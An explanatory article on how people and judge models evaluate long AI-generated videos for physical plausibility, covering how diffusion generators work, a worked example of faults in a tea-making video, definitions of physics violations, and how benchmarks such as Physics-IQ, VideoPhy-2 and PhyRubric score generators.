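# Helping people evaluate long generated videos and their physical plausibility

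## Long generated videos and the people who check them

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces video, now usually with sound, from a written description, a still image or existing footage. The best results look like camera footage at a glance, but a longer look may reveal a spoon sliding through the side of a cup, or a wall changing colour with nobody near it. *Physical plausibility* is the degree to which the events in a video could happen under ordinary physical laws, given its premise. People still do most of the judging, but they miss many errors and cannot watch everything the generators produce. Tools to help them include software that tracks objects through a video and software that flags suspicious moments.

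### How a generator makes a video

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how roboticists use generated video, describes the standard method, which starts with compression. One second of 720p video at 24 frames per second holds about 66 million colour values, far too many to work on directly with a reasonable amount of computation. A network called a variational autoencoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into frames. All the later steps work on the latent.

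In training, engineers take the latent x₀ of a real video and bury it in random noise, one small step at a time:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · (fresh Gaussian noise)

Here β_t is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds. The square roots keep the overall spread of the values steady as noise replaces the picture. The network learns to reverse this process. It takes a noisy latent x_t and the step number t, and outputs an estimate ε_θ of the noise ε mixed in so far. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over many videos and steps. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a clean latent remains, which the decoder turns into frames.

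The network generates all the frames of a clip together. It is now usually a diffusion transformer, in which each patch of the picture at each moment can use information from every other patch in the clip. This is how a cup can keep its handle throughout the clip.

Conditioning steers this process, which would otherwise produce an arbitrary video, towards the one the user wants. The generator converts the prompt into numbers that feed into each denoising step. A common technique, classifier-free guidance, computes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, then pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. The user can also steer the generator with a picture, by supplying the first frame and letting the generator fill in what follows. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (August 2026) announces that one such generator now lets users control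 the last frame as well.

The training error above contains no term for mass, volume or solidity. A generated cup holds its tea because the cups in the training footage did, and the model reproduces that behavior only approximately. Mei and colleagues list the typical results: objects that appear, disappear or deform in physically impossible ways. They also find that generators struggle to follow instructions, especially in long videos.

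If every patch of a video can draw on every other, doubling the video's length roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Makers of longer videos therefore use *autoregressive generation*, in which the video is generated in pieces, each conditioned on those before it. Omni 1.1 extends a video in steps of 10 seconds, up to 40 seconds in all. Each extension uses up to 10 seconds of earlier footage, whereas previous models, according to Google, used only the final second. Anything that left the screen before that footage begins has no direct influence on the next piece, although reference images of a character or product can supply some of what is missing. Errors in that footage do influence the next piece, so they can build up as the video goes on.

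Interactive worlds apply the same idea to single frames. Genie 3, the Google DeepMind system that opened to US subscribers in January 2026, generates frames one at a time in response to the user's movements (Starling Lab at Stanford, 2026). Each new frame depends on up to a minute of earlier frames, according to The Decoder.

### Lengths and uses in late 2026

Video models can now generate 15 to 30 seconds of footage in a single pass. Google made Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generally available on 5 November 2026, and Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) reports that it generates clips of 3 to 15 seconds, up from a maximum of 10. Google markets it for whole advertisements and short product explainers. Users can also extend a clip into a longer sequence, and Google promises that people, products and settings will stay the same from shot to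 shot, according to Infobae's *Qué ofrece Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash para la creación de clips* (2026). At $0.07 per second for 720p, two minutes of footage would cost $8.40, not counting discarded takes, so cost does little to stop people from generating more video than anyone will check.

With Seedance 2.5, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, doubled the length of video its model can generate in a single pass from 15 to 30 seconds. The launch post, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), describes extending a video repeatedly to reach several minutes, and lists film and advertising among the intended uses. It also describes editing by timestamp, which lets a user change a chosen stretch and keep the rest. If a person checking the video identifies when a fault starts and ends, the user can repair that stretch without remaking the whole video.

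Seedance 2.5 also has customers outside advertising. IT之家's *字节火山引擎启动 Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用，第一批定向供应 20 家工作室*, a Chinese technology report from October 2026, describes a trial of a 4K version with 20 studios and directors, whose projects include a television series and a film. In *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速*, for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 张 writes that other companies are bringing Seedance 2.5 into industrial training, product design and the production of training data for robots.

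Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes photorealistic worlds, made from text or images, that users explore and change in real time, so the order of events isn't fixed in advance. The company unveiled Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, and three weeks later *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its opening to Google's AI Ultra subscribers. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice the limit of Genie 3. These figures need some caution, because they imply a one-minute limit for Genie 3, while The Decoder reported that Genie 3's worlds held together for "multiple minutes". *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, from The Indian Express, lists games, interactive lessons, film prototypes and robot simulation among the uses.

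The makers of video models are fairly open about what still goes wrong. Mediasat reports that Google acknowledges Omni 1.2 has trouble with complex physics and fast sports action. ByteDance says the physical plausibility of complex motion and interactions between several subjects could be improved, according to 王 in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次视频生成时长升至30秒*, for Wallstreetcn. DeepMind's list of problems with Genie 4, quoted by The Indian Express, includes *object permanence*, the principle that an object continues to exist while it is hidden or out of frame. The trouble grows as a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene. Long videos assembled from shorter ones have a similar weakness. Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, from September 2026, presents a system of cooperating AI agents as a remedy for identities that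 drift and failures that cascade from one stage to the next.

### A two-minute video of someone making tea

Suppose a generator makes a two-minute video from a prompt asking for a person making tea in a quiet kitchen. The person spoons sugar into a cup, pours from a kettle, puts the kettle back on the counter and, at 0:44, carries the cup to a table. The camera follows and later returns to the counter. The video looks good but has four faults.

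| Time | What the video shows | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0:14.0 to 0:16.5 | The spoon passes through the side of the cup | Close viewing |
| 0:40 | The tea keeps rising after the pouring has stopped | Physical reasoning |
| 1:05 | The camera returns to the counter and the kettle is gone | Memory |
| From 1:20 | The person's face and the colour of the wall slowly change | Comparison across time |

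Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* documentation gives a rate of 24 frames per second. At that rate, the video has 2,880 frames, and the spoon passes through the side of the cup in 60 of them. Most of those 60 look fine as stills, because a spoon standing in or behind a cup is normally half hidden. To notice the error, the viewer has to be looking at the cup rather than the face and see the spoon move through the china, probably on a replay at reduced speed.

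The tea rises smoothly in the middle of the picture, and a viewer can watch it with full attention, find it rather pretty, and still not notice the problem without asking where the liquid is coming from. If the cup is 7 centimetres across and the level climbs by one centimetre, about 38 millilitres of tea have come from nowhere. Two stills, one from before the rise and one from after, would show the change in level but not whether someone had poured in between.

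In the kettle example, no single frame is wrong, and a person who started watching at 1:00 would see an ordinary counter. To spot the fault, a viewer has to remember the kettle from 21 seconds earlier and notice that nobody was there to move it. The way generators extend video helps explain this kind of failure. If the generator works in ten-second pieces and draws on the ten seconds before each, the piece that begins at 1:00 depends on footage from 0:50 onwards, which doesn't show the kettle.

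Memory helps less with the face, because the change takes 40 seconds, any two neighbouring frames look identical, and the viewer's idea of the person shifts along with the picture. A viewer who compares a frame from 1:20 with one from 1:58 can easily see the difference. The face is a clearer error than the wall, since evening light could make the wall look warmer but nothing in the scene could change the distance between the person's eyes.

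The errors with the spoon, the tea and the kettle are *violations*, visible events that break a physical law or the continuity of an object or person. The slow change is *drift*, a gradual unintended change in quality, colour, identity or layout. *Fault* covers both, along with failures to follow the prompt, such as showing a person making coffee when the prompt asked for something else. An aid that helps with one fault may not help with another. Slow motion helps people spot the error with the spoon but, if anything, makes the drift harder to see.

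### People, judge models and the counting of mistakes

Most generated videos have no correct version to compare them with. For a generated video of someone making tea, there is no recording of a real event, and many different videos would fit the prompt equally well. A physics simulator could check the spoon's motion only if someone supplied the shapes, masses and forces, which the video doesn't include.

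Judging physical plausibility also depends on what the prompt asked for. Google's demonstration prompts for Omni 1.1 include a library where shelves and books float weightlessly, and a scene in which time freezes while the camera circles. An automatic test for gravity would mark the library scene as implausible. A person who has read the prompt would accept the floating books but still object if one passed through a shelf.

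How much a fault matters depends on how the video will be used. An advertiser may care only about what the audience notices. Mei and colleagues describe how roboticists use generated video to test the policies that control robots and to produce demonstrations for training them. In these uses, a wrong contact between gripper and cloth can do harm even if every viewer finds it convincing. People need to be asked about the physics to find this sort of error, because asking whether a video looks good will not reveal it.

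A *rater* watches a video and scores it, compares it with another, or annotates it, for example by marking where each fault starts and ends. Much of this work is informal. Google suggests that creators generate three or four cheap drafts and compare them side by side, so anyone choosing a take is also a rater. A *reviewer* only checks faults or *segments* that a model has proposed. A segment is a continuous stretch of video with a start and an end time.

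The proposals come from a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. A *judge model* is a VLM that scores a video or reports its faults, and a *flag* is its mark on a video or segment that may be faulty. Judge models commonly receive only a sample of the frames. At one frame per second, the judge model gets 120 stills from the tea video, about three of them from the spoon's passage. According to Gangwar, Genie 4 already uses a related arrangement, in which a Gemini model monitors the scene during generation to keep planned events on track. But that is a different task from noticing that a kettle is missing, and longer sessions still show inconsistencies.

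*Precision* is the share of a judge model's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real faults that it flags. Suppose a judge model raises five flags on the tea video. Three are correct: the spoon, the kettle, and the changing face and wall. The other two mark a curl of steam and a reflection, both harmless. Precision is 3/5, or 60%, and recall is 3/4, or 75%. A reviewer who checks the five flags can discard the two false ones, which raises precision to 100%. Recall stays at 75% because the model didn't flag the fault in the tea, so the reviewer isn't directed to it.

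It is easy to raise precision or recall if the other is allowed to fall. A model that raises a single flag, on the spoon, has perfect precision and a recall of 25%. One that flags every second of the video misses nothing but saves the reviewer no time. A false flag wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's attention, while a missed fault stays in the film, and which error is worse depends on the job.

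Measuring recall also requires a complete list of the real faults, which in practice comes from raters. If they overlooked the rising tea, the list has three entries and the judge model's recall becomes 3/3. A better model might raise the same five flags and a sixth on the tea. Four of its six flags would be right, a precision of 67%, but only three would match the incomplete list, so its measured precision would be 50%, below the first model's 60%.

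## What counts as a violation of physics in a generated video

Two careful raters can watch the whole tea video, miss nothing, and still list different faults because they disagree about what counts as a fault. Any recall figure therefore depends on which definition of a fault is used.

A video is physically plausible, with no violations, if it shows something a camera could have recorded under ordinary physical laws and the video's premise. The events don't have to be likely or match what the user asked for.

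An unseen cause, such as a hidden magnet or an invisible thread, can explain most strange movements, so a rater should accept one only when the scene gives some reason to expect it. For example, a rater can assume that a kitchen has a second lamp outside the frame, since kitchens often do, but shouldn't explain a missing kettle by assuming that an unseen intruder took it.

The premise is any difference from the real world that the prompt specifies, such as the weightless books in Google's library scene. It suspends only the physical laws that conflict with it. A violation is a single event, and a video becomes less plausible as violations become more numerous or more central to the action.

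### Looks, prompts and reference footage

A generated video can look good and still violate physics. *RISE-Video* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to score generated videos for physical rationality and the smaller GPT-5-mini to score them for visual quality. Among the six commercial generators, Seedance 1.5-pro ranked first on visual quality, with 96.2%, and last on physics, with 70.7%. People also judge the two separately. *Proprio* (2026), which presents a method for improving the physics of generated video, had voters compare videos that started from the same image. They preferred the method's physics in 67.9% of comparisons, while most saw no difference in visual quality.

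A rating form has to score physics separately from appearance, or raters may overlook bad physics in a video with good lighting. Raters for *PhysLoop* (2026) give separate scores from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility, visual realism and causal consistency, and are told not to raise the first because a video looks attractive. *WBench* (2026) uses a single five-grade rating, from Perfect to Bad, for realistic looks and sensible physics together, so a developer whose video is rated Poor can't tell which of them to fix.

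A video can look synthetic without violating physics. Waxy skin can reveal that a video was generated even when everything in it moves correctly, and a crudely drawn ball can still bounce realistically. Some raters are too lenient with a video because a machine made it. To prevent this, the guidelines in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) require annotators to apply real-world standards and make no allowance for the limits of generators.

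Whether a video follows its prompt also needs a separate score. In *SPAR* (2026), raters judged whether the main action and its outcome occurred, and separately whether the motion was plausible. In *CoVEBench*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generators that edit existing videos, and their results show that a single score can hide many failures. Edits by the model Wan2.7 passed 82% of the questions about following instructions and 80% of those about realism, but only 57% of the edits passed every question of both kinds.

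It is tempting to avoid all this by comparing the generated video with a correct one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysInOne*, can do so because they simulated about two million videos from known physics. Their metric, Physical Motion Fidelity, uses a Fourier transform to break each video into patterns that repeat across the picture and over time. It then compares the share of the video's total energy, E, that falls on each pattern:

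PMF = −ln( ½ Σ |E_generated − E_reference| )

A higher score means a closer match to the reference. Starting the same fall elsewhere in the frame or showing it in dimmer light doesn't lower the score, but a fall that runs upwards scores badly. The metric measures agreement with only one of many plausible outcomes, so a ball that bounces left where the reference ball bounced right would usually score badly too, although both bounces are possible.

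Across the ten model versions that Zhou and colleagues list, the correlation between the metric and human ratings is about 0.49, which suggests a weaker relationship than the high correlation they report. For example, the generator CogVideoX scored higher than Stable Video Diffusion on the metric (2.88 versus 2.75), but its human rating was less than half as high (2.98 versus 6.09).

### The main kinds of violation

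Benchmarks divide violations up in different ways, but most of their lists include these six kinds.

| Kind | Example | What would excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and collision | A spoon passes through the side of a cup | The spoon is behind the cup |
| Gravity and force | A dropped apple stops in mid-air | A string holds it |
| Conservation of matter | Tea rises after the pouring has stopped | Someone is still adding liquid |
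| Permanence | A kettle disappears while the camera is elsewhere | Someone had the chance to move it |
| Causal order | A glass shatters before the hammer arrives | Something else hit it first |
| Light and shadow | A shadow points towards the lamp | A brighter lamp stands out of frame |

These kinds of violation overlap. In a clip from *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025), a knife cuts a tomato at the three o'clock position but the cut opens at eleven o'clock, which is an error in both contact and cause and effect. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) handles this overlap by letting raters tick several of eight labels, starting with the most obvious problem. Some lists also have a separate category for materials, which covers errors such as water that behaves like gel or a rigid object that bends like rubber.

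Object permanence is the hardest part of deciding what counts as a physics violation. To diagnose errors in edited videos, Wu and colleagues run a judge model twice, once with a physics prompt and once with a prompt for generation artifacts, which are errors that look like rendering failures. The physics prompt covers solid objects passing through each other, faulty gravity and inertia, misplaced shadows, and materials that behave incorrectly. The artifact prompt covers ghostly duplicates, flickering textures, scrambled lettering, merging fingers, and objects that suddenly appear or vanish. Under each prompt, the judge model must ignore errors covered by the other. Each score starts at 10 and loses two points for each severe problem and one for each minor problem, down to zero.

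Under these rules, the tea video would lose two physics points for the spoon and one or two for the rising tea. It would lose no physics points for the vanished kettle, because the rules treat a missing object as an artifact. Liu and colleagues count object permanence as physics, and so does *PhysicsLENS*. Separating artifacts from physics errors may help developers, since a flickering texture and a wrong trajectory probably need different fixes. But a rater sees only that the kettle has vanished, which real kettles don't do, so the definition used here counts it as a violation. A hand that has six fingers throughout is a better example of a pure artifact, because it looks wrong without breaking any law of physics.

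Zhou and colleagues gave their human raters a different kind of rule. The 34 raters ranked 801 generated videos in groups, without knowing which model had made which, after first watching the simulated reference. Six guidelines applied:

- moving objects should closely match the reference in timing, direction, acceleration and interaction;
- they should respect the physical constraints that the prompt implies;
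- motion should be smooth, without jitter or impossible jumps;
- shapes should stay stable;
- things should remain what they are, so a ball shouldn't turn into a bird;
- nothing should appear, vanish or duplicate itself.

Severe violations beyond these, such as teleportation or an unexplained reversal of gravity, put a video at the bottom of its group unless the prompt explicitly justified them. It is hard to separate severe violations from lesser ones. An object that vanishes breaks the sixth guideline, but if it reappears across the room, it has teleported, which is a severe violation. The first guideline also makes the human ratings depend on the reference, so a plausible video with a different ending could rank below one that reproduces the expected ending with slight flaws.

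### Magic, luck and things out of sight

Bai and colleagues wrote 260 prompts for scenes that can't happen. One describes a person pouring milk into a half-full glass while the amount of milk in it stays the same. If the generated video shows this, a rater should not mark the constant level as a violation, since the prompt requires it. Wu and colleagues' judge model applies the same principle, and *Coda-DaVinci* (2026) uses the task's "intended physical rules" as the standard for judging physics. Annotators for *Physics Question Scene Graph* would mark the constant level as a violation, because they assess physics by real-world laws alone, regardless of the prompt. That rule is simpler to apply and would suit someone collecting training footage for robots, but it lowers a generator's score for following the prompt.

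If the milk rises normally instead, the physics is fine but the video doesn't follow the prompt. Generators used to do this a lot. In *T2VPhysBench* (2025), all ten models scored poorly when the prompts told them to break physical laws, and *PhyWorldBench* has a category of "Anti-Physics" prompts. *Impossible* also covers more than *implausible*. Bai and colleagues count snow in Singapore and a handshake between Albert Einstein and Donald Trump as impossible, but neither is a physics violation.

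An unlikely event can be physically valid even if the prompt didn't ask for it. If a ball hits the rim of a bin, then the wall, and drops in, the rater should answer that nothing is wrong, however suspicious it looks. Raters might mark it down if they work from a reference video or take "plausible" to mean "probable". Arithmetic helps to tell unlikely events from impossible ones. A ball dropped from height h onto a hard, still floor rebounds to e²h, where e is its speed just after the bounce divided by its speed just before. Without an extra source of energy, e can't exceed 1. If e is 0.75, a ball dropped from one metre rebounds to about 56 centimetres. A very bouncy ball could reach 90 centimetres, but a rebound to 120 centimetres would be a violation.

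A cut can hide an event without violating physics. Suppose a glass tips over the edge of a table, the video cuts to the floor, and the glass lies there in pieces. An ordinary fall connects the two shots, so the rater should report no violation and note that the impact isn't shown. If the glass was clear and the pieces are green, the rater should report a violation, because the cut doesn't explain the change. *SemComp-Bench* (2026) similarly counts a disappearance when it is a physical event in the scene, but not when it is only a change of shot. The *PhysLoop* raters might be less lenient, since a video passes only if it completes the prompt's core event with plausible physical relationships. They can also answer N/A on an individual score, and the averages then exclude that answer. Wu and colleagues' judge model can only output yes or no. Leniency about cuts has a drawback, because a generator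 that always cut away before the impact would never show an impact incorrectly.

A similar problem arises when the requested event never happens. If the prompt asks for a falling glass and the glass stands on the table for ten seconds, the rater should give full marks for physics and a failing mark for following the prompt. *Coda-DaVinci* uses this rule, counting omitted actions under instruction following and allowing a plausible static scene to score highly. People who want to rank generators by their physics have good reason to object. Suppose generator A drops the glass in all 100 of its videos and gets the physics right in 70. Generator B drops it in only 40 of its 100 videos and gets the physics right in 30 of those, while the glass stands still in the other 60. On physics alone, B scores 90% and A scores 70%. The success rate in *PhysLoop*, which counts only videos that complete the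 event plausibly, is 70% for A and 30% for B. Among the videos in which the glass falls, B is slightly ahead, at 75% to 70%. All three calculations use the same ratings, so the remedy is to report event completion next to the physics score.

Mass is harder to judge because a video doesn't show it directly. Suppose the prompt describes a box full of lead and the person in the video lifts it with one finger. *PhysicsLENS* scores such scenes from 1 to 4 on visible plausibility and, separately, on whether the behaviour demonstrates the hidden property. The lift should score well on plausibility, since an empty box could move exactly like that, and badly on the hidden property. A box that nobody touches would also score badly on the hidden property, so raters should record whether the video contradicted the property or didn't test it. It seems cleaner to let the premise suspend physical laws but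 to treat a wrongly depicted object as a failure to follow the prompt. A roboticist might still call the lift a violation of physics because the lead is part of the premise.

If the prompt doesn't specify mass, a rater has to allow any reasonable value. A small ball can knock a large one across the room if the small one is steel and the large one is hollow. But whatever their masses, a freely rolling ball can't knock a stationary one forwards and keep its original speed, because the second ball's momentum has to come from the first. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by discarding prompts that nobody could verify, such as one in which honey takes hours to fall onto toast.

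### Yes or no, or how bad

Raters who agree on every event in a video may still disagree about whether it passes. *SemComp-Bench* uses a yes/no question about the whole video, and one brief, subtle violation near the edge of the frame is enough to fail it. Tilak and colleagues, whose questions concern whether a video shows what its prompt describes, were more lenient. Their two annotators gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt and ignored momentary glitches if the action held up for most of the video. In the tea video, the spoon passes through the cup for 2.5 seconds out of 120, which is a failure under *SemComp-Bench*'s rule but would probably be ignored under Tilak and colleagues' rule.

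Under the strict rule, raters don't have to agree on how much a violation matters, but the rule becomes less useful as videos get longer. If a generator has an independent 5% chance of a violation in each ten-second stretch, its ten-second clips pass 95% of the time, its two-minute videos 54% (0.95¹²) and its ten-minute videos only 5%. A generator with a 20% chance per stretch passes 7% of the time at two minutes and practically never at ten. At ten minutes, almost every video from either generator fails, so the result is little help in telling which generator is better.

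Graded scales keep more of the difference, but they combine several things in one number. On the five-point scale in *Coda-DaVinci*, a 3 means a noticeable local error in a still recognisable process, and a 2 means that at least one central interaction is clearly implausible. Whether the tea video gets a 2 or a 3 depends on whether stirring in sugar is central to making tea. The deductions in Wu and colleagues' scheme are easier to trace, but ten small errors lower the score as much as five severe ones, and the scheme doesn't adjust for length. With ranking, as Zhou and colleagues use it, raters don't have to decide what a 3 means, but they can't give ties, and the best video in a group gets the top score even if all of them are bad.

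For long videos, it makes more sense to have raters record the time, kind and severity of each violation, and to calculate the verdict afterwards. The expert annotators in *Physion-Eval* (2026) do roughly this, locating each problem in time and explaining which physical principle it breaks. The list can yield a yes/no answer, a rate per minute or a weighted score. But it takes much longer to produce than a single score. A rater can choose a 3 with one click, but may need several replays to find where the spoon enters the china and where it comes out.

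## How benchmarks score physical commonsense in video models

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the videos that generators make from them. These benchmarks are meant to measure *physical commonsense*, the expectations about the physical world that people pick up from everyday life without studying physics. Few benchmarks require raters to list every violation and when it happens, because that takes too long. Most use a quicker rule. The same fault may lower a generator's score sharply under one benchmark's rule and not at all under another's.

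### Comparison with a filmed outcome

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark for which they filmed 66 small experiments. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 videos of eight seconds. A generator receives the first three seconds, or only the final frame of that clip if it can't take video as input, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. It usually also receives a description that doesn't give away the result. In one experiment, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row, and the generator takes over when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second.

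Software then finds the pixels where something moves in the real video and in the generated one, and measures how well the two regions overlap:

IoU = (pixels with motion in both videos) / (pixels with motion in either video)

If the dominoes sweep over 1,000 pixels in each video and 600 of those pixels are shared, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 43%. Physics-IQ calculates this overlap once for where the motion happens, once frame by frame to include timing, and once weighted by the amount of motion in each place. A fourth measure, the mean squared difference between pixel values, detects changes in appearance, such as a ball that changes colour. Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly (their average overlap in location is 0.678), so Physics-IQ scales the final score to make the match between real takes equal 100.

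The scores from early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Google's VideoPoet led with 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although Sora's videos were the hardest for a VLM to tell from real ones. Sora often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and a cut looks like motion across the whole frame. The overlap measures can also overrate implausible videos. Stable Video Diffusion invented objects and moved them implausibly, yet it matched the location of the real motion about as well as Sora did. Like Zhou and colleagues' metric, Physics-IQ also penalises possible outcomes that differ from the reference.

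Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found further problems when they checked the benchmark's 198 test cases. In 69 of them the prompt was unclear or wrong. One prompt, for example, put a paintbrush on a rotating platform when only the brush rotated. In 59 cases the recording contained motion that had nothing to do with the physics under test. They rewrote the prompts, removed the stray motion from the comparison, and gave every case equal weight with a new score:

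s = ¼ [ min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_IoU / r_IoU) ]

The sum covers the three overlap measures. Each v compares the generated video with the first real take, and each r compares the second real take with the first.

When they tested six generators both ways, 4 of the 15 pairs changed order. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, and xAI's Grok Imagine Video took the lead with 34.8 out of 100. Sora 2's results were the most unstable. On the original scoring, better prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. With the *original* prompts, a model of the same name had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, 30 points higher than in April 2026. Any score for a commercial generator therefore needs a date. When Rädsch and colleagues wrote in June 2026, the highest score on the original benchmark was 62.6, about twice VideoPoet's.

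### Ratings from people

For *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) had people score videos without a reference video. They chose 197 actions, such as hula-hooping and bending an object until it breaks, and had a language model write 20 prompts for each. Seven generators made videos from a test set of 590 prompts. Three raters each gave every video two scores from 1 to 5, one for *semantic adherence* (whether it shows what the prompt describes) and one for physical commonsense. The benchmark averages the three raters' scores on each scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and passes a video that gets at least 4 on both.

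Raters don't see the prompt when they judge the physics, so a video doesn't lose physics points for ignoring its prompt. They also mark whether the video follows specific rules, such as "the ball should go down". Videos broke rules based on the conservation of mass or momentum most often, violating about 40% of them, compared with less than 20% for reflection and buoyancy.

The best generator, Wan2.1-14B, passed on 32.6% of the prompts and on 21.9% of a harder subset. Bansal and colleagues built that subset from the 60 actions on which another generator, CogVideoX-5B, had never passed. CogVideoX-5B therefore scored zero on the subset, although it came second on the full set.

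Averaging can hide a violation that only one rater noticed. If two raters give a 5 and the third gives a 1 because a ball passed through a racket, the mean is 3.67, which rounds to 4, and the video passes on physics. The one rater who disagrees may well be right when the fault is easy to overlook. A low score also doesn't show a developer what went wrong. The marks on individual rules help, but they don't determine the score.

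### Lists of questions and rubrics

*PhyWorldBench* scores videos against yes/no standards that annotators write separately for each prompt, instead of relying on a general impression. Basic standards cover the objects and the event, and key standards cover the physical effects that would follow in real life. A video succeeds only if it meets all of them. The benchmark has 350 scenarios, each worded three ways, for 1,050 prompts. Among twelve generators from 2024 and early 2025, Pika 2.0 did best, with a success rate of 26.2%. On the prompts for impossible physics, no generator got above 4.2%. For one of these, a glass in which the wine has reversed gravity, a typical response was a still picture of an ordinary glass of wine.

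A video model can score higher when the prompt states the physical outcome. CogVideoX-1.5 got the physics right 12.3% of the time when the prompt described only the event, and 17.7% when it also described the physical consequences. A benchmark whose prompts state the outcome therefore tests a somewhat different ability from one whose prompts leave it out.

*Can Your Model Separate Yolks with a Water Bottle?* (Tezcan, Sanli and colleagues, 2025) automates the questioning. Its benchmark, PhysVidBench, has 383 prompts about improvised tools, such as a squeezed bottle that sucks up an egg yolk, and 4,123 questions, about 11 per prompt. VLMs tend to describe things that aren't there when asked directly about a video, so one model first writes eight captions for it, and a language model then answers the questions using only the captions. The right answer is always yes, and a yes based on any one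 caption is enough. The best scores were 35.7% on questions about actions and procedures and 23.4% on questions about timing and the order of events.

Under this rule, an extra impossible event may not lower a video's score. For the tea video, the questions would cover the spoon, the pouring and the walk to the table, since the prompt mentions them. No question would cover whether the kettle was still on the counter at 1:05. The spoon passing through the china wouldn't lower the score either, unless it made a caption contradict the prompt.

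In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote a more detailed list for each prompt, called a rubric, before generating any videos. Language models drafted the rubrics and people revised them. One prompt is for a video of a desk lamp that lights up when someone turns its key switch. Its semantic items cover whether the lamp and switch are there, the key turns and the lamp lights. Each physics item gives an expectation and the visible signs that would count as a failure, and has one of four severity levels.

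| Severity | Example of a failure | Highest physics score still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Objects pass through each other | 1 |
| Core | The central interaction runs in reverse | 2 |
| Major | The lamp lights but the desk beneath it stays dark | 3 |
| Minor | An untouched object slowly changes colour | 4 |

A video with no failures scores 5. Otherwise the worst failure sets a cap, c, and every further failure of major severity or above takes off one point:

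physics score = max(1, c − max(0, h − 1))

Here h is the number of failures that are major or worse. If the desk stays dark and the video has one other major failure, the score is 3 − 1 = 2.

A physics item can also get the verdict "not shown". If nobody turns the key, the video gives no evidence about how the lamp would respond, so that item neither passes nor fails. A video that never shows the central event gets no physics score.

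Ten generators made 2,433 videos of five to six seconds from 245 prompts covering mechanics, optics, heat, electricity and the visible effects of sound. An AI agent filled in the verdicts, and people then checked each one against the video. This is faster than having people judge from scratch, but it may lead them to accept some of the agent's mistakes. A video passes if it scores at least 4 on both semantic adherence and physics.

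| Outcome | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Passes | 16.9% |
| Shows the event fully but breaks physics | 5.9% |
| Shows the event incompletely | 52.2% |
| Never shows the event | 25.0% |

Seedance 2.5 had the highest pass rate, at 44.2%, followed by Google's Veo 3.1 at 36.2%. The best freely downloadable generator, Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5, had a pass rate of 14.9%.

The 5.9% is better read as the share of videos that reach the stated outcome but break physics in some other way, so it can make physics look like a minor problem. Chen and colleagues calculate that 74.1% of the videos that fully show the event also get its physics right, and they conclude that the main bottleneck is following the prompt. But this depends partly on the fact that their prompts all state the outcome. If the key turns and the lamp stays dark, the video has broken the link between cause and effect, but it has also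 failed the semantic item about the lamp lighting, so it goes into the "incomplete" row. Missing consequences of this kind were the most common violation in the study, at 24.0% of the total. Among the videos that received a physics score, 40.8% got a 1 or a 2.

The 74.1% also has a weakness that Bansal and colleagues gave as a reason for not reporting such a figure. A generator that followed only one prompt in a thousand, but got the physics right that one time, would score 100%.

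A rubric can only catch failures listed in advance. This one also checks only the direction and order of changes, not their speed or size, so a ball that falls at half the proper speed passes.

### How older scoring rewarded avoidance

Before PhyRubric, benchmarks usually gave every video a physics score, even if nothing happened in it. A video of a lamp standing still, or of a glass that never falls, could get a 5, so a generator could raise its average physics score by leaving out events that are difficult to generate.

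Chen and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring their own videos in the older way. The average physics score of every freely downloadable generator rose by 0.16 to 0.59 points on the five-point scale, with the largest gains for those that avoided the event most often. LTX-Video-2B left the event out of 44.5% of its videos, and would have moved ahead of two much larger models, Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B and Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would have ranked second on physics, behind only Seedance 2.5, although it came eighth out of ten on the share of videos that pass. The two commercial generators avoided the event much less often, in 5.7% of videos for Seedance and 8.6% for Veo.

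*SPAR*'s tests on VideoPhy-2's hard prompts show a similar gap. Of the videos Wan2.2-TI2V-5B generated, 73.3% scored at least 4 for physics, but only 35.6% scored that high for following the prompt, and 27.2% did both. The headline figures in VideoPhy-2 and PhyWorldBench count only videos that pass on both, so they don't reward avoidance, but the physics score quoted alone can.

It is less clear whether avoidance is itself a failure of physical commonsense. Chen and colleagues argue that it is, because a generator that doesn't produce an outcome stated in its prompt probably hasn't learned how the cause leads to the effect. That may be true of some videos, but a lamp that stays standing could also mean that the generator processed the prompt poorly, and the video alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

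### Relations between two objects

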